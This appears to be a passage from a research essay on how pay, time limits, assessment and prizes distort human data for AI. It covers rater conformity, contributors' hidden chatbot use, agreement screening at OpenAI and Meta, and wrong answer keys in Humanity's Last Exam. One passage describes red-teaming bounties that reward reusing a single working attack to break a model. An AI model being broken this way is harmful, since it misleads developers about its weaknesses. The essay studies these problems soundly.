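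A five-cent bonus had no noticeable effect, but each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. Workers who were offered a bonus only if they found every mistake their peers had found didn't clearly do better than workers offered no bonus, perhaps because some gave up. The conditional bonus also cost less than paying everyone more, at an average of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

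Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pairs of pictures, but they improved handwriting transcription only a little and had no measurable effect on speech transcription. Ho, Suri and colleagues argue that a bonus works only if extra effort improves the result. Proofreaders found 0.42 more mistakes for each additional minute they spent, but in the two transcription tasks, slower workers weren't noticeably more accurate. The handwriting was easy enough that people got 95% of it right without a bonus. Workers got only 75% of the speech right, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the speakers had strong accents and workers probably couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

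The researchers recommend running a small trial at a flat rate to see whether people who take longer do better. In the lawyer's comparisons, they probably would, because checking the law takes time. The bigger obstacle is that paying a bonus for quality requires a way to recognise it. A collector can count how many planted spelling mistakes a worker finds, but usually has no answer key for which of two replies is better.

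Some people also work honestly when they could profit from cheating. *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, Vaughan's notes for a 2016 tutorial, describes a study in which 175 Mechanical Turk workers rolled a die in private and received 25 cents for each point they reported. The reports would average 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed a six. The actual average was 3.91. In a second version, 232 people each reported 30 rolls, and only one claimed a six every time. Skimming may be more common than lying, though, because people who skim can tell themselves they did the task.

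### Time limits in AI data work

Those experiments used small tasks that have little to do with chatbots. The evidence about time pressure from AI work is mostly testimony. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, including contractors, and TechEquity is a campaign group. The union has an interest in the findings, and in its press release about the study, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), its president called on data workers to join.

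The organisations found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the percentages don't measure how common a problem is across the industry. Among the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because of the time limit, and 33% did so frequently every week.

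Skipping is better than guessing, but it can still distort a dataset. If raters with a five-minute limit skip long answers, the collector gets fewer judgments of them, and a disproportionate share of those judgments comes from raters willing to rush.

In the interviews, a rater at Telus, a company that supplies human data to Google, said they might have five paid minutes to decide whether a three-hour YouTube video broke the rules. A rater who took ten minutes would still be paid for only five, which they said made it harder to be accurate. A former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing.

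The same person had done red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find weaknesses. Contributors had two hours for each attempt and earned nothing if they didn't break the model in that time. This rule gives someone who has found one attack that works a strong reason to reuse it with the details changed. The collector could pay for hundreds of successful attacks and learn about only a few weaknesses. This is a prediction based on the pay rule, and the worker didn't say whether people did it.

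### Contributors who use AI

A chatbot makes the fast option much faster. Suppose it can pick an answer and write the lawyer's explanation in two minutes. The lawyer could then submit 30 comparisons and earn $240 an hour, if reviewers still reject 20%. A careful lawyer who expects to work another 100 hours on the project would earn $5,700 in that time. The lawyer with the chatbot would earn as much in 24 hours, if the tasks didn't run out. For someone who cares only about the money from this project, the threat of dismissal is a deterrent only if reviewers catch most people who do this before then.

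In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, said they had used one to answer open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures in its literature review and reports a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026.

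Of those researchers, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of the 100 had seen answers they believed came from AI. That 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers or workers. Some researchers may have missed AI answers, and those who worried about the problem may have been more likely to take the survey. Among people with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had seen such answers. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

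Expert projects have the same problem. For the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One had used it and shared an apparent dismissal letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that using AI was the quickest way to get removed and that "tons" of people had been caught. Cox gives no total, and some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so the article shows that this happens but not how often.

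Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit contributors from using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in systems to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

AI use is hard to confirm. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers on these projects must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from earlier research that nobody can yet reliably separate genuine human answers from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced text, especially when a person and a chatbot wrote the answer together. Most researchers in their survey who had spotted AI use relied on writing style or suspiciously fast work, and only five of the 44 had tried detection software.

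Even a fairly good reviewer would wrongly suspect some contributors. Suppose 30 of 100 contributors use AI, and a reviewer identifies 24 of them but also suspects seven of the 70 who don't. If the collector dismisses all 31 suspects, almost a quarter of them will have done nothing wrong. Those seven may find it hard to defend themselves, because the internal document forbids reviewers to tell contributors why they suspect AI. Statistical checks across many labels can help, since they don't depend on proving who wrote a single answer.

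### What AI-written answers do to the data

When a contributor submits a chatbot's choice without considering it, a collector who wanted a person to judge which tone is kinder or which explanation is clearer gets a model's judgment labelled as a person's. If the contributor submits a chatbot's answer as a demonstration, the new model learns to imitate the chatbot, including its mistakes. An AI-written rubric could spread one model's judgment to every answer that people grade with it.

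AI use also makes contributors' answers less independent. Suppose 30 of 100 raters consult the same chatbot and get the same answer, while the other 70 make unrelated errors of similar size. The average correlation between two raters' errors is then about 0.09, because there is a 9% chance that both used the chatbot. By the formula for raters who work under shared conditions, the 100 raters provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The collector may find the raters' agreement encouraging without realising that the chatbot produced much of it.

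Earlier studies reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues found that AI assistance also makes different people's writing more alike and narrows its vocabulary. When the survey asked about effects on research, 24 of the 127 researchers who answered mentioned more uniform responses and 29 mentioned threats to the validity of results. These are opinions, but they agree with the studies that compared texts directly.

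How much harm AI help does depends on what the data collector wanted. About half of the researchers who answered a question on acceptable use could think of cases where some AI help would be fine, most often correcting grammar or finding facts. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to find a court ruling and then reads the ruling has still made a judgment. Light editing is riskier than it looks, because some research suggests that language models can change a text's meaning and voice even when they edit lightly.

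AI-written labels may be better than the human ones they replace. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 language models with three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers on tasks from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as closely as the students agreed with one another, and more closely than the crowd workers did. A crowd worker who secretly used a good model might therefore submit more accurate labels. But the collector could have bought the same labels directly for much less, and would then have known that a model wrote them.

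### Ambiguous items and unskilled raters

The same study supports another explanation for poor labels, that the items are ambiguous. The three students were the researchers themselves, so they had no piece rate to maximise, but they still disagreed often. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

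The texts that divided the students also divided the language models and the crowd workers. Skimming to earn more per hour can't explain the models' disagreement, so much of the disagreement probably came from the texts or the instructions rather than from lazy raters. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

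But ambiguity doesn't explain everything. The crowd workers had the same instructions as the students and were still less consistent with them than the models were. They may have lacked training or tried less hard, and the study can't separate those possibilities because it didn't vary anyone's pay. Its coders also looked for a single feature in political texts, whereas raters of chatbot answers often have to weigh several qualities.

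The pay experiments help to separate effort from skill. Proofreaders found more mistakes when they had a reason to try harder, so low effort had been part of the problem. People transcribing accented speech did no better with a bonus, which suggests they lacked the skill. A collector with poor labels could look for the cause by randomly assigning raters to groups that label the same items under different conditions. Clearer guidelines should help if the items are ambiguous, more paid time if raters are rushing, and training if they lack skill.

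The causes can also make one another worse. In the planet experiment, people paid per graph found fewer of the faintest dips than either people paid for each mark or the volunteers who had originally searched the same graphs. Faint dips take longer to find than obvious ones, and a flat rate per graph discourages spending that time. The lawyer has a similar incentive to rush when two answers are close in quality. Those comparisons take the longest to judge properly, and a reviewer will find it hardest to prove that a hasty choice in them was wrong.

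## Trainees and raters under assessment: answering for the grader

When two answers are close in quality, a rater may find it easier to predict which one the reviewer will choose than to judge which one is better. If the collector judges raters by how often they agree with a reviewer, predicting the reviewer's choice also earns them a better assessment.

### Reporting the reviewer's verdict

Suppose the employment lawyer thinks Answer B is better but estimates from past feedback that there is a 70% chance the reviewer prefers Answer A. The platform offers less work to raters who disagree with reviewers, and the lawyer expects each disagreement to cost $20 in future earnings. Picking B has an expected cost of 0.7 × $20 = $14, and picking A has an expected cost of 0.3 × $20 = $6. The lawyer therefore expects to lose $8 more by answering honestly, on a task that pays perhaps $10.

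More generally, let p be the chance that the reviewer prefers A, L the cost of a disagreement, and h the amount the lawyer would give up to answer honestly. The lawyer picks B only if

h > (2p − 1) × L

The formula doesn't include how much better B is than A, so a serious mistake in A protects the data only if it makes the lawyer less willing to misreport or the reviewer more likely to notice.

Suppose the lawyer judges 100 pairs. In 50 of them, the lawyer is 90% sure that the reviewer prefers the same answer. The other 50 are like the pair above. If those odds are accurate, honest answers will match the reviewer's 45 times in the first group and 15 times in the second, or 60% overall. Guessing the reviewer's answer gives 45 and 35 matches, or 80%. A collector who requires 75% agreement would dismiss the lawyer for answering honestly, but would keep them if they misreported their judgments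 in the second group.

Agreement among raters also doesn't prove that their ratings are sincere. If ten lawyers all expect the reviewer to prefer A, and all worry enough about the penalty, they will all pick A whether or not any of them thinks it is better, and the reward model will learn their guess about one reviewer's preference.

Prendergast's (1993) *A Theory of “Yes Men”* models this problem in firms that have to rely on a supervisor's opinion to judge their workers. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sketches a version in which a boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can work hard to estimate it accurately, and the boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by paying the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. Prendergast shows that this gives workers an incentive to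 conform, and that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that they stay honest.

An employee with no idea what the boss thinks should report their own estimate, because it is also their best guess at the boss's. The same is true of a lawyer whose ratings are assessed by a competent reviewer they know nothing about. The problem begins when the lawyer learns the reviewer's tastes, and an obvious way to learn them is through the feedback that teaches raters to do the job better.

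### Selecting raters by agreement

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it chose contributors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked a model's answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' written replies to delicate requests and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The cut-offs were about 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the final choice was subjective. About 40 contractors produced the training data and did the main evaluations.

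Meta set stricter tests for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers in a 42-question test, which covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers. In another test, they had to match the preferences of Meta's team on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%). Other tests covered grammar, reading and writing. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that these tests seem to concern demonstrators, and that Meta doesn't make clear whether the raters who supplied preference data took them.

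People who answer honestly often agree less than Meta's test required. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters chose the same summary as the researchers about 73% of the time and agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves about 73% of the time. Someone who honestly agreed with Meta's team on 73% of questions would have about a 5% chance of getting more than 26 out of 31. Meta's questions may have been much easier than choosing between summaries. If they weren't, the test favoured candidates who thought unusually like the team or were unusually good at guessing its answers.

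Screening didn't obviously make OpenAI's raters more consistent. Screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while unscreened raters from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers didn't design this comparison to test screening, and they had wanted raters who were alert to sensitive content, who may not be the raters most likely to agree.

Recent projects still test candidates against reference answers. *PLLuM* (2025), which developed Polish models, had candidates rate and rank 100 items that experts had already labeled, discussed the errors with them, and let only those who agreed with the experts often enough do the real work. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which concerns data for testing Russian-language models rather than training them, set the pass mark at a matching coefficient of 0.7. When a candidate's score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor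 read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This gives a candidate who noticed something the supervisor missed at least some chance to explain it.

Some collectors don't select raters for agreement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that for a large dataset in 2022, Anthropic's researchers chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries who were instructed to give their own opinions rather than follow an outside rubric.

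Collectors can change many labels without changing anyone's answer, by choosing which raters to keep. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed raters who answered inconsistently, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They filtered for inconsistency rather than disagreement with a reviewer, so the figure doesn't measure how much labels change when raters are screened for agreement.

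### “What the client might want”

Fieldwork suggests that many data workers think about the client's answer. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada interviewed workers at an Argentine company and Venezuelans who worked through online platforms. Most tasks involved labelling images, social media posts or search results rather than comparing a chatbot's answers.

Managers at the Argentine company encouraged workers to think about "what the client might want". Most of the workers there said they would defer to the client when unsure, because the client knew what the system was for and how it would make money. A worker who doesn't know what a label is for may sincerely believe that the client's interpretation is better, so deferring isn't necessarily a goal separate from labeling accurately.

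Other cases look more like misreporting. A Venezuelan worker called Gonzalo said that on a task labelling hateful posts, the client wouldn't count “kick the latinos out” as hateful and would mark a worker wrong for disagreeing. A Latino worker might well find the phrase hateful and still label it harmless. Workers given another set of instructions read that the client valued their “individual opinion”, and then that people who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid.

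The workers had a lot to lose. The Venezuelans typically earned around $20 a week, when the country's minimum wage was worth about $1 a month, and one with diabetes relied on earnings from a platform to pay for insulin. Some workers wrote guides in Spanish to help others understand tasks, keep their accuracy scores high and avoid bans. These guides probably prevented many honest mistakes, since the workers often had limited English, but the guides could also spread one person's theory of what the client wanted to every reader.

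*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of annotation companies, found that staff defined quality as doing what the client expects, and that every company had at least two layers of people checking the annotators' work. This hierarchy limited annotators' judgment but also gave them useful guidance. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) reports that full-time annotators rarely questioned managers' and clients' influence on how they understood the data.

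Newer testimony comes from people who rate chatbots. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces an investigation for which the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products who worked for the contractor GlobalLogic. One said that when two raters gave different ratings, they had to hold a “consensus meeting”, in which the more domineering one “bullied” the other into changing their answers. Junior members of expert committees can face similar pressure. When a pair has to reach consensus, their final agreement is always 100%, so it doesn't show how much they disagreed at first.

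Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. If so, conformity in those meetings would distort Google's measurements of its models rather than the training data. The investigation relies on a few interviews, so it can't show how often raters give in.

Raters probably defer to reviewers more often when they lack expertise, because someone who can't judge an answer may still be able to guess what the reviewer will say. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

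### When the audience's views are known

Experiments can isolate the effect of assessment more easily than fieldwork can. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political questions, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their answers to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative or did not describe. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after they took a position.

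People who knew their audience's political views shifted their own stated views towards the audience's. Those who didn't know weighed more considerations and tried to anticipate objections, provided they hadn't already taken a position. People who had taken one put most of their effort into defending it. A rater who chooses an answer and then explains it to a reviewer is in much the same situation, so the explanation may defend the choice rather than check it.

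The experiment supports the idea that assessment can make people more careful, but only in limited circumstances. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Those that improve it involve an audience whom people respect and whose views they don't know, and no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A rater who gets regular feedback from the same reviewer soon learns that reviewer's views.

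In *The social context of accountability*, an experiment closer to a rater's job, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, some expected a reward for accuracy, and half heard that a supervisor had already rated the interviewer poorly. Those who were accountable and knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. The researchers had expected accountability to make people think more carefully when they didn't know the supervisor's opinion, but found no such improvement.

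Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than what was most accurate.

### Demonstrations for an assessor

A demonstrator under assessment has a similar incentive, but gives a whole performance rather than making a choice. The demonstrator, the intended audience and the instructions all affect what the model learns to imitate.

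The InstructGPT demonstrators were contractors who had passed OpenAI's screening, and they wrote for researchers who had already graded their trial answers. OpenAI told contributors to work out what the user wanted. It asked them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. A demonstrator who followed the training instructions exactly could therefore have written answers that the same researchers would later mark down.

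At Meta, demonstrators wrote for content managers, who approved their answers, edited them or sent them back. According to *Llama 2*, the managers checked that each answer fit the conversation, followed the user's instructions, contained no writing errors and avoided harmful content. The paper doesn't list factual accuracy among these checks. The demonstrators may well have had other instructions to be accurate, but a hurried one who cared only about approval had more reason to check the spelling than the facts.

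Some demonstrations are staged. The Argentine company that Miceli and Posada studied helped a large e-commerce firm train software to detect forged identity documents. Workers photographed their own and their relatives' documents, then changed names, addresses or portraits to make fakes. The client therefore knew for certain which documents were fake and where they had been changed, which is hard to establish in real cases. But office workers following instructions may not alter documents the way forgers do, so software trained on their fakes might miss other kinds of forgery.

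In the fieldwork, workers on one platform also role-played an automated assistant for a social media company. They had to answer users from a list of supplied facts and finish each conversation as quickly as possible. If they couldn't answer a question from the list, they had to apologise and offer a related fact instead. A chatbot trained on those conversations would learn to change the subject, even when the worker knew the answer and would have given it outside the task.

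### What observed professionals do differently

Hospitals provide some of the clearest evidence about how people act when an assessor is watching. Auditors observe whether staff clean their hands when they should, and electronic sensors can keep counting hand cleanings after the auditors leave.

In the São Paulo intensive care unit described in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, human observers recorded staff cleaning their hands on 64.7% of the occasions that called for it. Sensors recorded 70.6% over the same period, so the two methods roughly agreed. When no observer was present, the sensors recorded 40.3% across more than 26,000 occasions. These occasions covered the whole day and night, so differences between shifts may explain some of the gap.

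Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method*, compared the same hours on days with and without an observer in a German intensive care unit. A student sat openly in the ward for ten morning sessions while Wi-Fi dispensers recorded every use. The student saw staff follow the rules 70% of the time. From the dispenser counts, the researchers estimated that the figure without an observer was about 53%. That estimate is rough, since in the hour they had chosen for their main test, dispenser use was only slightly more than half as high on days without the student, which would imply a figure below 40%. Use fell back as soon as each session ended, and staff evidently already knew what to do.

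The identity of the observer may matter too. A hygiene specialist whom the German staff knew well had recorded compliance of 80% to 85% over the years, compared with the student's 70%. Earlier studies found larger effects of observation. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites one in which staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour when observed and eight times otherwise.

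The audit is hard to keep secret. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff described colleagues spotting the auditors and telling others to wash their hands. Some hospitals brought in students nobody recognised, but staff soon worked out who they were.

These studies are about hygiene, and none involved training an AI model. They make it plausible that a surgical trainee would work differently in a recorded exam, or that a doctor would speak differently to an actor playing a patient. The size of the difference probably depends on the behaviour. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, observation has more effect when compliance is easy and people usually neglect it. Being examined is therefore more likely to make a trainee announce each step than stitch more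 neatly. Likewise, a student in role-played counselling can easily add the sympathetic phrases on a marking sheet, but the person playing the client can't show whether the advice would have helped.

People may still give better demonstrations when they know they are being watched. A collector who wants a robot to clean its hands properly should prefer nurses who knew they were being watched, but one who wants to predict how infections spread needs to know what nurses do when they are alone.

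### When agreement is what the collector wants

The strongest defence of agreement tests is that many collectors want their own judgment applied to more cases than they have time to judge themselves. Coyne calls this "extension" and quotes the InstructGPT researchers: "we are aligning to our preferences". On this view, a rater who predicts what the researchers would say is doing the job correctly, and the collector is entitled to overrule or replace one who doesn't. The rater's real judgment here is their best prediction of what the researchers would choose.

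That defence works best when the researchers have thought their standard through and explained it. In the lawyer's case, the reviewer may prefer A only because they haven't noticed the legal exception. The collector presumably wants the verdict the reviewer would reach after checking the law, so a lawyer who predicts the hasty verdict isn't supplying what the collector wants.

Collectors may instead want evidence they don't have, such as an expert's knowledge of the law or the public's view of what is offensive. Coyne argues that removing people who disagree with the designers is then self-defeating. If the goal is to learn what the public thinks, agreement among raters is a poor test of quality, because members of the public disagree with each other. Agreement among experts makes more sense as a check on facts, but only if the experts haven't all been guessing the same reviewer's opinion.

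Raters often have to work out from their instructions which of these jobs they have. OpenAI told its raters to ensure that outputs were “helpful, truthful, and harmless”. Coyne points out that this instruction doesn't specify whether raters should apply the company's idea of harm, the community's or their own. Some raters may then defer to the reviewer while others give their own opinion, and the collector will have no record of who did which.

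A little evidence suggests that selecting raters by agreement doesn't ruin the finished model. In the InstructGPT project, unscreened raters also strongly preferred the new models' answers to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. OpenAI also split its screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group, so they had evidently learned preferences that people outside the training group shared.

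But GPT-3 was a weak baseline, and all five groups had passed the same screening. None of these studies compared a model trained on data from raters selected for agreement with one trained on data from raters who weren't. Nor did any compare models trained on watched and unwatched demonstrations, so the studies can't show how much of a grader's taste ends up in the model.

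## Prizes, rankings and reputation: experts performing for peers

Unlike a rater who has reason to blend in for fear of dismissal, an expert competing for a prize has reason to stand out, and may want colleagues' admiration as much as the money. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, collected through a contest.

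Developers use HLE to test models rather than train them, so its errors don't directly affect what models learn, but they do mislead people about what models know. The answer key for each question is the answer its writer supplied. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark.

### How a question won a place

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature in January, sets out the rules for contributing questions to the benchmark. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers required question writers to give their names and institutions for accountability.

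For many academics, authorship may have mattered more than the money. The prize pool comes to only about $38 for each question that reached expert reviewers. One contributor noted in *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, that other papers had cited the paper's first version 91 times in a little over three months. In a later post, *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, the same contributor was surprised that the paper had appeared in Nature, so the prospect of publishing in such a famous journal probably wasn't what attracted people.

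Before anyone reviewed a question, the submission site tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did, to allow for lucky guesses. The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached expert review. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, then chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set from among them.

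A wrong answer key helps a question pass this filter. If the employment lawyer submits a question about notice periods with the wrong key and the models answer it correctly, the site records that the models failed. If the lawyer then rechecks the law and corrects the key, the models' answers match it and the question is rejected. The lawyer doesn't have to be dishonest, because most people with a wrong key don't know it is wrong. But the models' answers were a sign that the key might be wrong, and the lawyer had little to gain by checking it.

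Contributors could also reword a question until the models failed. The organisers encouraged them to change details such as the number of answer options when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam*, the contributor sweenesm describes writing a question in a way that might make it harder for language models, and thinks others may have done the same. That question didn't make the final set, for reasons sweenesm doesn't know. Rewording can make a question more demanding or more ambiguous, and either change may cause the models to fail.

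### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

Removing the questions that models answer correctly can greatly increase the share with wrong answer keys. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 50 (5%) have wrong keys. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound drafts, which leaves 190. They never match a wrong key, so all 50 faulty drafts survive. Of the 240 remaining questions, 21% have wrong keys.

If e is the share of drafts with wrong keys and s is the share of sound drafts that the models solve, then

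share of surviving questions with wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The share of surviving drafts with wrong keys rises as models improve, from about 10% when they solve half of the sound drafts to about 51% when they solve 95%. The next table varies the other assumptions and keeps s at 80% wherever there is a filter.

| Invented case | Remaining questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 5% of drafts wrong, no filter | 5% |
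| 5% of drafts wrong, filter | 21% |
| 10% of drafts wrong, filter | 36% |
| 5% of drafts wrong, filter, reviewers catch half of the wrong keys | 12% |
| 5% of drafts wrong, filter, reviewers catch 90% of the wrong keys | 3% |

There is evidence that wrong answer keys are concentrated among questions where models disagree with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 (91%) had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. Those 63 questions make up about 1% of all the questions in the study.

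HLE's filter used weaker models on much harder questions, so a model's disagreement with the answer key was much weaker evidence that the key was wrong. Even so, a low error rate among the attempts could leave wrong keys in a large part of the test. About 19% of attempts passed the filter. If every wrong key passed and reviewers removed none, an error rate of just under 3% among all attempts would become about 15% among those that passed, close to the organisers' own estimate for the public set. The calculation is rough, because one question could account for several attempts and reviewers did remove some errors.

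### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse checked 321 questions with its literature-searching agent, Crow, and some independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers and supported about half. Another 20% or so depended on how one interpreted the question.

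One of FutureHouse's examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect the element to be a solid at room temperature. A question like this would look clever in a contest, and a model that gave the more sensible answer, radon, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

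The organisers checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. Much of the difference comes from how they counted. They used several reviewers per question, and the rate rose to 25% when they counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected. They estimate a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

The organisers also argue that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some outside reviewers didn't realise that a multiple-choice question may ask only for the most plausible option. Both points are reasonable, but reviewers also can't catch mistakes in an answer that rests on an experiment only the question's writer has seen. Both sides had something at stake, since FutureHouse was demonstrating its own agent and the organisers were defending their own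 test. Even by the organisers' figures, experts dispute nearly one in five answers in these subjects.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts and several AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected and approved 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections concerned formatting or the worked solution rather than the answer key. When the answer itself had a defect, the defect was usually that it was wrong (69% to 97% of cases, depending on the subject).

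One corrected question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question asks how often the second model should accept a draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently when drafting and when checking. A hardware expert might be proud of that answer, but in theory the rate is exactly 1, and any model that gave this textbook answer would have been marked wrong.

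Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test than on the original. They gained 30 to 40 points on the items where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or key. Part of that gain comes from the method, because the models' own answers were among the evidence for the corrections. The researchers also work for Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested, though the one in their main comparison gained about as much as the others. The errors had made all seven models in that comparison look less capable, but correcting the test didn't change the models' ranking.

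The filter can also make comparisons between models unfair. As sweenesm points out, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out after the deadline for prize entries, so the site had screened most questions only against other models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 8.0% for o1, which was part of the filter, and 13.4% for the newer o3-mini, which wasn't. The filter may not explain the whole gap, because o3-mini may have been better at these questions and answered only those without images.

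Several revised versions now exist. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of vetted questions. The HLE organisers launched a bug bounty to find errors and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, in its overall ranking of models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

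### Separating prizes from the filter and the review

FutureHouse blamed the question writers' incentives. That is plausible, but the contest combined prizes with a filter that favoured wrong answer keys and a review too short to catch many of them. The invented example reaches 21% without any prizes.

The review guide that Phan and colleagues published gave reviewers three to five minutes per question and didn't require them to solve questions that would take longer. The organisers say they didn't expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, since many were so specialised. Such a reviewer mostly sees whether a question looks precise and difficult, so the contributor has more reason to polish the wording than to recheck the answer key.

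The more careful checks covered only samples of the questions. Before release, the organisers had students from leading US universities fully solve 200 questions, used the results to remove or revise similar ones, and then did the same with another 200. One warning sign they used was that most of a writer's earlier questions had been rejected. This could help identify people submitting carelessly in the hope of a prize, but also people new to writing such questions.

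The contest also allows a comparison that could help isolate the effect of the cash prizes. Submissions stayed open after the prize deadline, and the organisers received thousands of questions from late contributors, who could no longer win cash but still had to get past reviewers. The organisers describe these questions as similar in difficulty and quality to the earlier ones. If that is right, the cash prizes probably weren't the main source of errors. But the organisers don't give separate error rates, and late contributors could still have been motivated by co-authorship, which some of them received.

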